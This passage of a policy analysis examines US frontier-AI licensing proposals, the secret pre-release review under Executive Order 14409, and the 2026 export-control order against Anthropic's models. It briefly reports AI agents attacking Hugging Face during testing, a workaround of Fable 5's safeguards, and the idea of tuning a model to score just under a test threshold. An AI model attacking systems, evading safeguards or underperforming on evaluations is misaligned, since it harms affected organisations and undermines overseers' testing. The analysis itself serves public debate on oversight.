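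### Can officials measure the danger before release?

A licensing law has to define which models it covers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and sets the threshold at 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that no research ties this number to catastrophic risk. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at coding. It used more computing power on each answer, which is not included in training compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also finds that computing power at the time of use matters more than it used to.

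Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing power used for failed training runs or to generate artificial training data. Developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them under the threshold. The definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be slow to change, because the energy secretary could change it only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

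Warner's bill is based on capability instead. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks, and a board would choose the tests. Capability is closer to the real concern, but "could be modified" might include a great many models. Khan objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber capability, and that under OpenAI's plan CAISI would develop them with the firms it evaluates.

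Cyber capability is still easier to test than most other dangerous capabilities, because a model either breaks into a test network or fails to. Results on AISI's hardest cyber range clearly separated the two Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol. Regulators could use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, rather than to judge which are dangerous.

But test results can go out of date within a month, as those for Mythos Preview did, so a licence would need an expiry date or a duty to test again after major changes. Tests also measure what a model can do under set conditions, while *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that effects after release remain uncertain and vary with how a developer releases the model. Officials would still have to decide how much capability is too much, because test scores can't determine that.

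### Should a public body decide?

A flaw in widely used software can harm people who never dealt with the company that built the model. They have no say in the company's decisions, while the company profits from the release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups therefore asked the Senate in September to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. OpenAI also accepts in its blueprint that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules.

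The main objection to licensing concerns what governments would do with the power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects control to drift towards intelligence agencies. Once they classify the important information, outsiders can no longer check their decisions, and the agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide. An agency that tests every model before release could also delay a release by testing slowly.

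The US government's behaviour in 2026 partly supports this fear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 has become a licensing system in which "nobody knows what the requirements are". Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint in August, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) notes that the US has no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence should trigger action.

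These are good reasons to distrust informal control, but a statute could remove several of them. Anthropic's framework offers a way to limit an agency's discretion. The agency could act only if:

1. the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
2. the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
3. the evaluator had too little time or access; or
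4. the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could not act solely on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could ask a court for a quick review. Leicht also wants Congress to legislate soon, and hopes that strong outside evaluators will keep expertise from becoming concentrated in the security services. Because of these limits on the agency, it could do little about a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

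The choice of agency also matters. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen and Fidler, 2026) describes a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that relies on the Commerce Department and independent auditors. The paper warns that the word "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices.

Companies could also gain too much influence over their regulator. Khan notes that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to persuasion by the firms with the most technical knowledge. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests waiting periods before officials take jobs at companies or company staff join the regulator, and panels that represent several interests.

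### How much time does delay buy?

Suppose that makers fix 1% of the remaining flaws each day. The share fixed after n days is:

share fixed = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Makers have fixed about 26% of the flaws after 30 days and about 88% after 210 days. The table also shows the results if they work at half or twice that speed.

| Delay | Where the period comes from | 0.5% a day | 1% a day | 2% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
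| 21 days | Warner bill | 10% | 19% | 35% |
| 30 days | Longest review under Executive Order 14409 | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 90 days | Usual disclosure period | 36% | 60% | 84% |
| 210 days | About seven months | 65% | 88% | 99% |

The 1% is only an illustration. If makers repaired flaws at a constant rate, the Zero Day Initiative's median repair time of 96 to 119 days would mean they fixed about 0.6% to 0.7% of the remaining flaws each day. At that rate, they would fix less than a fifth of reported flaws in 30 days and about three-quarters in 210.

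A delay clears the most flaws in its early days. At a rate of 1% of the remaining flaws a day, the first month clears 26% of the original flaws and the seventh only about 4%, but keeping the model off the market may cost just as much in the seventh month as in the first.

The model assumes that someone has already found the flaws. If a licence kept a new AI model from everyone, defenders could not use it to search their code, and the flaws that only it can find would remain unfixed. Delay therefore works best when defenders get early access, as in Project Glasswing.

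The calculation leaves out the time users take to install patches and the flaws that new code keeps adding. The repair rate is unlikely to stay constant, because makers may fix the easy flaws first or may speed up with AI help. The formula also treats every flaw as equally dangerous. An attacker may need only one, and out of 10,000 flaws, 1,200 would still be open after 210 days.

Attackers may also get a comparable model before the delay ends. The security expert Bruce Schneier assumes that rival frontier models are at most a few months behind Anthropic's and that open models are less than a year behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026). IAPS's *After Mythos* puts China seven to eight months behind the United States. A US licence could therefore delay attackers who can use Chinese models by about 210 days at best, and by much less if the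 law doesn't cover a close rival.

CEPA concludes that restrictions can at best delay determined hackers. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it well. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that every business that uses software strengthen its defences within the next few months, and a licence could give some of them time to do so.

### Is the gain worth the cost?

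A licence would delay useful products, and the paperwork would burden small firms most. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. Companies might also move their work to countries with weaker rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation", and President Trump has dismissed talk of AI destroying humanity as a hoax.

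High thresholds can exempt most small firms. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. But thresholds don't help small customers who would have to wait for a better defensive tool.

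Controls on models can also draw attention away from fixing vulnerabilities. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that they could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and divert money from better cyber defences. Schneier argues in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) that the problem is the general rise in AI capability, not any single model, and that a real solution needs collective action that is currently impossible.

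Supporters can answer that having no licensing law also has drawbacks. Lawfare warns that another jump in capability could force an unprepared government to choose between a crackdown and accepting the model. Companies already face government intervention under unclear rules, so a predictable licence might burden them less than the present arrangement. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many attacks a month's delay would prevent. The case for licensing is strongest when the delays are short, apply to a few highly capable models and leave defenders with access.

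### Free speech and the need for a statute

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If publishing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence to publish one is a prior restraint.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people produce with it, but not the weights. In the closest precedent, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged US rules that required him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but did not extend its ruling to object code, the form that machines run. The appeals court later withdrew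 the opinion, so it binds no other court.

Weights look more like object code, because they are long lists of numbers that a computer uses and people cannot read directly. A developer could reply that publishing weights is a way to share ideas, because researchers study them and build on them, but the question remains unsettled.

Even if weights are speech, Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to survive a First Amendment challenge if it has fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act within a short deadline and, to ban a film, to go to court and prove the case for the ban. The court also had to review the case promptly. A licence that makes the developer prove its model safe fits poorly with the rule that the censor must prove its case. One of Anthropic's options fits better, because the agency would have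 to sue to stop a release.

The government would find it much harder to defend a ban on publishing AI research. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat such a ban as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Congress would also have to pass a law, because under the major questions doctrine US courts require clear authority from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that existing statutes are not enough for a general licensing system. They also warn that agencies' normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

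Congress was not close to passing such a law in the autumn of 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that in late September it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. One dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The draft would also override state AI laws, and Khan warns of a gap if Congress overrides them before federal testing is ready.

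### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation instead. The law would apply to a company because of its size or activities, such as its annual spending on AI research, regardless of the properties of any one model. US law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because their products change too quickly for separate rules on each.

This approach avoids many disputes about counting training compute. It also lets officials examine risks that a review of a finished model would miss, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a model causing harm inside the company before release. A company-wide rule could have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face while still being tested.

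Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what entity-based regulation would require of a covered company, so a legislature could ask only for reports or could require a licence to operate. The threat of losing that licence would be powerful, but officials might hesitate to withdraw it over one dangerous model, since that could shut down services that millions of people rely on. A separate power over individual models would let them respond more proportionately.

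Spending is also an imperfect sign of danger. Anthropic's proposal combines company size with training compute, which exempts large firms that do no frontier work. But it would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

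## The US government's review of models before release

While Congress argued over licensing, the White House set up its own review of AI models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can tell the NSA to test models, but it cannot force a private company to hand one over unless a law authorizes it. The administration therefore calls the review voluntary, while critics say companies have little real choice.

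### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. The lead fell to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review works as follows:

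1. The agencies develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development will count as covered.
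4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The terms of access have to protect the developer's secrets and guard against insiders.
5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access, so the whole process could take more than a month. Reporters often missed this. In *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, for example, O'Brien (2026) described a review of up to a month before public release.

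Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order does not rule out requiring one under other laws, because section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers unchanged. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Section 5 also rules out any right to enforce the order in court, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not rely on the order to challenge the decision.

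When the order was issued, Anthropic and OpenAI already had voluntary agreements to give the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order added a classified threshold, gave an intelligence agency a leading role, and gave the government a say in who gets a model first. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the review could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

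### The draft with 90 days

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. That draft would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Lawfare reports that the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing ceremony, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and worried that it could make it harder for American companies to compete with China, according to CyberScoop.

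The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the signed order cut the period to 30 days but kept the core of the design, including the classified review. The cut may be smaller than it looks, because Gizmodo's account suggests that the draft's period ended at wider release, while the signed order's period ends at release to trusted partners, who then have their own period of early access.

If reviewers tell software makers about the flaws they find, a shorter review gives the makers less time to fix them before the model is released. At the illustrative repair rate of 1% a day, makers would fix less than half as many flaws in 30 days as in 90.

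### The GPT-5.6 release

The government began to influence releases before it had finished designing the review. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company's next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to The Information. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

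OpenAI released the preview on 26 June to around 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the limit applied to all three versions: Sol (the most powerful), Terra (cheaper) and Luna (the cheapest). OpenAI describes Terra as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy. Officials may have had good reason to worry about Sol, but Terra had no new ability that would explain limiting its release.

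OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes the company's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to make the model available to everyone that day. A few hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

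The restriction on GPT-5.6 was short. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Adam Conner quotes this report in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and thinks the episode made government approval a formal part of releasing a frontier model.

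### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not describe its contents. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so many observers had expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

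Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. They asked to continue A/B testing, in which a developer compares two versions of a model, without government interference during development. The White House agreed, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with staff from more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Gao, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 2026).

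What the public knows of the contents comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings. They gave this outline to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models, and it does not restrict them after release.
- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
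- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release. Tests on a nearly finished model show more accurately what customers will receive. But a review this late cannot prevent harm during development, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, confirmed the exemption for open models with three people familiar with the policy. The exemption may not last, since, according to Gao, two people at the meeting told reporters that the government would not test open-weight models "for now".

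Open-source developers are exempt from the review, but they complain that they lack information about it. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had generally kept smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings. These companies cannot tell how firm their exemption is, or whether a closed model they build later would need a review, while their largest competitors have read the rules and helped to shape them.

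In late August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not reveal which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. On the day of the signing, the White House had said that it was not overseeing all new models, because doing so would harm free speech and innovation.

### The lawsuit over the records

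In August, the non-profit group Protect Democracy filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. The group asked for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority the government was relying on. It sued on 1 September, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

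The two sides then reached an agreement on the request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official list of the withheld records. As of 6 November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

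Even so, the list gives the best official evidence of how the review works. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The only record the government cites on legal authority is a draft of the executive order from 24 May. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD.

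The earliest of these messages is dated 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and more than a month before the framework was ready. This fits Altman's account of officials approving customers one by one. The latest message is dated 17 September, so officials were still clearing customers two months after the broad launch of GPT-5.6.

### Is this a licence in fact?

Whether the review amounts to a licence depends on what would happen to a developer that skipped each part of it.

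| Part of the review | If the developer goes ahead without it | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests and designation as a covered model | The order sets no penalty | A classification |
| Up to 30 days of government access | The order sets no penalty | Voluntary pre-release review |
| Joint selection of trusted partners | The order sets no penalty, but officials have cleared partners by name | Approval of customers, with no legal duty to seek it |
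| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Unknown, because OpenAI complied | A request |
| Approval of the broad launch of GPT-5.6 | Unknown, because OpenAI waited | Preclearance, if a company cannot safely refuse |

No part of the review is legally a licence, which supports the administration's account. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as "stopping short of formal licensing". An analysis in Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit through the order, because it cites no statute that would allow one. Courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose one.

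Conner accepts that no single step creates a licensing system but argues that the steps add up to one. The government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In Conner's view, the export-control order against Anthropic's models was an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI complied two weeks later because it had seen what could happen. Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, predicted at the signing that the order would produce an involuntary licensing system. On 26 June he wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that events had proved him right. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described the review to Gao as a "soft compliance" system in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

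The order of events supports Conner but does not prove why OpenAI complied. As a company that sells to the government, OpenAI had other reasons to stay on good terms with it, and it may have shared some of the security concerns. Altman's explanation to staff is stronger evidence, because he reportedly called the limited preview the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. That makes sense only if he expected a refusal to cause a longer delay.

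GPT-5.6 is also a single case from before the framework existed, so it is weak evidence of how the finished framework treats a company that declines. The best evidence against Conner would be a developer releasing a covered model over the government's objections without penalty. Until that happens, "voluntary" accurately describes the law, but the few companies that build closed frontier models have good reason to act as if they need permission.

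This informal arrangement gives companies less protection than a well-drafted licensing law would. A licence applicant normally knows the criteria, receives a decision by a deadline and can challenge a refusal. When a company agrees to a government request, a court has very little to review, even if the government could not lawfully have ordered the same thing.

### What secrecy protects

The government gave four grounds for withholding the records: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential business information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack the NSA considers feasible.

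There is also a reasonable case for keeping the partners' names private. Customer lists have commercial value, and a public list of who has early access would show thieves where to try to get in. This risk is real, since outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The review adds another risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that government systems holding details of models and cyber threats could become targets.

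These arguments are much weaker for the framework itself. The order calls for it to cover matters such as confidentiality, insider risk and how developers contact the government, and officials have already discussed it with staff from more than ten companies. In August an official suggested that the framework was unclassified. By the end of October the government was withholding all seven pages, partly on national security grounds, and said it could not safely release any part of them.

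### What secrecy costs

A developer can ask officials whether its model is covered, but there is no public threshold, so outsiders cannot check the answer or tell whether the NSA treats equally capable models alike. Ball suspects that the administration does not know which safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release. If Ball is right, publishing the framework would not help companies much, because the standard they need does not exist yet.

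The order provides no appeal, and it is not always clear whose decision a company would appeal. The order lets the NSA's director designate covered models, but the request to limit GPT-5.6 came from two White House offices. Gao reports that the National Cyber Director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce jointly lead the work, and that no single official is fully responsible for it.

Secrecy also leaves room for favouritism. Early access to a strong model is valuable because a bank, for example, can find and fix its own flaws while its competitors wait. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction. But according to O'Brien, he warned that the NSA director's discretion was a "dangerous precedent" and that the government could use it against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Conner imagines the administration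 giving the Republican Party's national committee early access before an election but refusing it to the Democrats' committee, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

These examples are hypothetical, and none of the reports on GPT-5.6 shows that politics decided who got access. But the names and criteria are secret, so the public cannot rule that out, and an honest administration cannot easily show that it chose fairly. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secrecy also leads to mistakes that more openness could prevent.

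One unsettled point listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, which depends on American companies for access to the strongest models it tests.

The government could reduce most of these drawbacks and still keep its tests secret. It could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the criteria for trusted partners, and name the partners once a model is on general sale. Conner wants Congress to go further and replace the informal system with a law. The president would get a clear but temporary power to restrict models, and would have to disclose each restriction. Companies could challenge a restriction in court, and Congress might also be able to overturn it.

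## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department used a 2018 export law to impose a compulsory licence on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a requirement missing from Executive Order 14409. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The controls lasted 18 days, and for the first two weeks no customer anywhere could use either model.

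### How US export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian items that also have military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

Many items subject to the rules can leave the country without a licence. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, but an exporter may also need a licence for an unlisted item if, for example, it is going to a foreign military intelligence service.

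Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, exports include sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second is called a deemed export, because the law treats the information as if it had gone to that person's home country. An engineer in Texas may therefore need a licence for export to Brazil to show controlled chip designs to a Brazilian colleague in the same office. The deemed export rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain protected status, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

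BIS usually adds licence requirements by publishing a regulation, but it can act more quickly by sending an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and that broader public rules often followed. Nvidia received an is-informed letter as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

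### From launch to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

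Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the workaround made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said it revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also recounts Sacks's claim that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

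At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models but did not say what evidence he had. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It switched off both models for everyone that evening and kept its older models running.

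More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal authority, his evidence and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. They also asked whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

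On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to a new letter and for their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's view that the talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the exemption covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Officials could not vet the general public as they could the named organisations.

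Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of Glasswing's members, including foreign ones, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic could have complied with the order and kept serving Americans if it had been able to tell which users were American. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

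Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. An address shows at best where a user is, and the letter also covered foreign persons inside the United States, such as a French student in Chicago. A passport would not show whether the letter covered a user either, because a French citizen with US permanent residence is not a foreign person under the rules.

Business customers made the task harder. Greenberg Traurig points out that requests also reach a model through other companies' internal tools, automated agents and products. If an American software firm builds Fable 5 into its coding tool, its engineers in several countries may send requests through one account. Anthropic would have had to rely on these customers to check their own users.

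HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so it could collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. With that data, a company could respond to a future order without cutting off all its users. But users would have to give up more personal information, and a foreign intelligence service could still use an American's account.

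### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, and on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations.

Section 4817 concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* sets out two steps:

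1. Under subsection (a), several departments, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, identify the technologies. They have to consider how far other countries have developed them and whether controls would work, and the process must include a period for public comment.
2. Under subsection (b), the commerce secretary controls exports of the technologies "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

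The second step helps the government because Congress expressly approved individual notices. The first step is a problem for the government because there is no public sign that the departments had identified Fable 5, Mythos 5 or similar models, or that anyone had asked the public for comment.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need approval from other departments. That may be correct, but it does not explain how the models became an identified technology. BIS could argue that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for a long consultation. This is a sensible reading of what Congress wanted, but it is hard to reconcile with the words of subsection (b).

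Section 4817 also requires the secretary to consider restricted countries and likely users when setting the level of control. Lutnick's order applied the same restrictions to a Canadian law firm as to a Russian spy agency. Section 4817(b)(4) forbids using the section to control anything protected by section 1702(b), which shields "informational materials" from another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The government would therefore have to show that this protection does not cover a model or its answers, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the protection as a limit that the export regulations lack.

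The other ground does not require an identification process. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence service of certain countries, or support that service's weapons and other military equipment. The countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. BIS has to find such a risk but does not have to prove that a particular buyer is a spy. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis.

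The order's breadth is a problem. Section 744.22 covers a short list of countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The government could answer that a ban limited to those countries would fail because a Chinese or Russian officer can open an account from anywhere under a false name. That is true, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a foreign spy might find useful.

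BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.22 with a "presumption of denial", so Anthropic had little prospect of getting licences for its ordinary foreign customers.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both grounds apply only if something subject to the rules is exported. When a lawyer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls and only the answer reaches Toronto. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

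Rozenshtein identifies three things that the government might have been trying to control:

| Controlled item | Who loses access | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Customers never receive the weights |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who would receive controlled information | Most answers contain none |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

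The case for controlling weights is the strongest, since anyone who has the weights has the model. But such a control would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, not its customers. Rozenshtein warns that it could exclude some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

#### BIS's past position on cloud services

To restrict foreign customers inside the United States, the government must show that using a model "releases" technology or source code to them. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.15, a release is an inspection that reveals the technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. Harvard Law Review concludes that it would be "a considerable stretch" to call a chat with Fable 5 a release, because the user never sees the weights, design or source code.

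Mayer Brown reports that industry has relied on three BIS opinions on cloud computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* summarises the first two. In 2009, BIS said that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses it to produce data and sends the data abroad. In 2011, it said that such a company does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can reach customers' controlled data. All three opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June.

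The opinions do not fit AI models perfectly. A cloud customer in 2009 rented a computer to do its own work. Fable 5 does much of the work itself, so BIS could argue that Anthropic, as the source of the model's answers, is more like an exporter than a company renting out computers. But this argument concerns the content of the answers and does not show that the customer has received the model.

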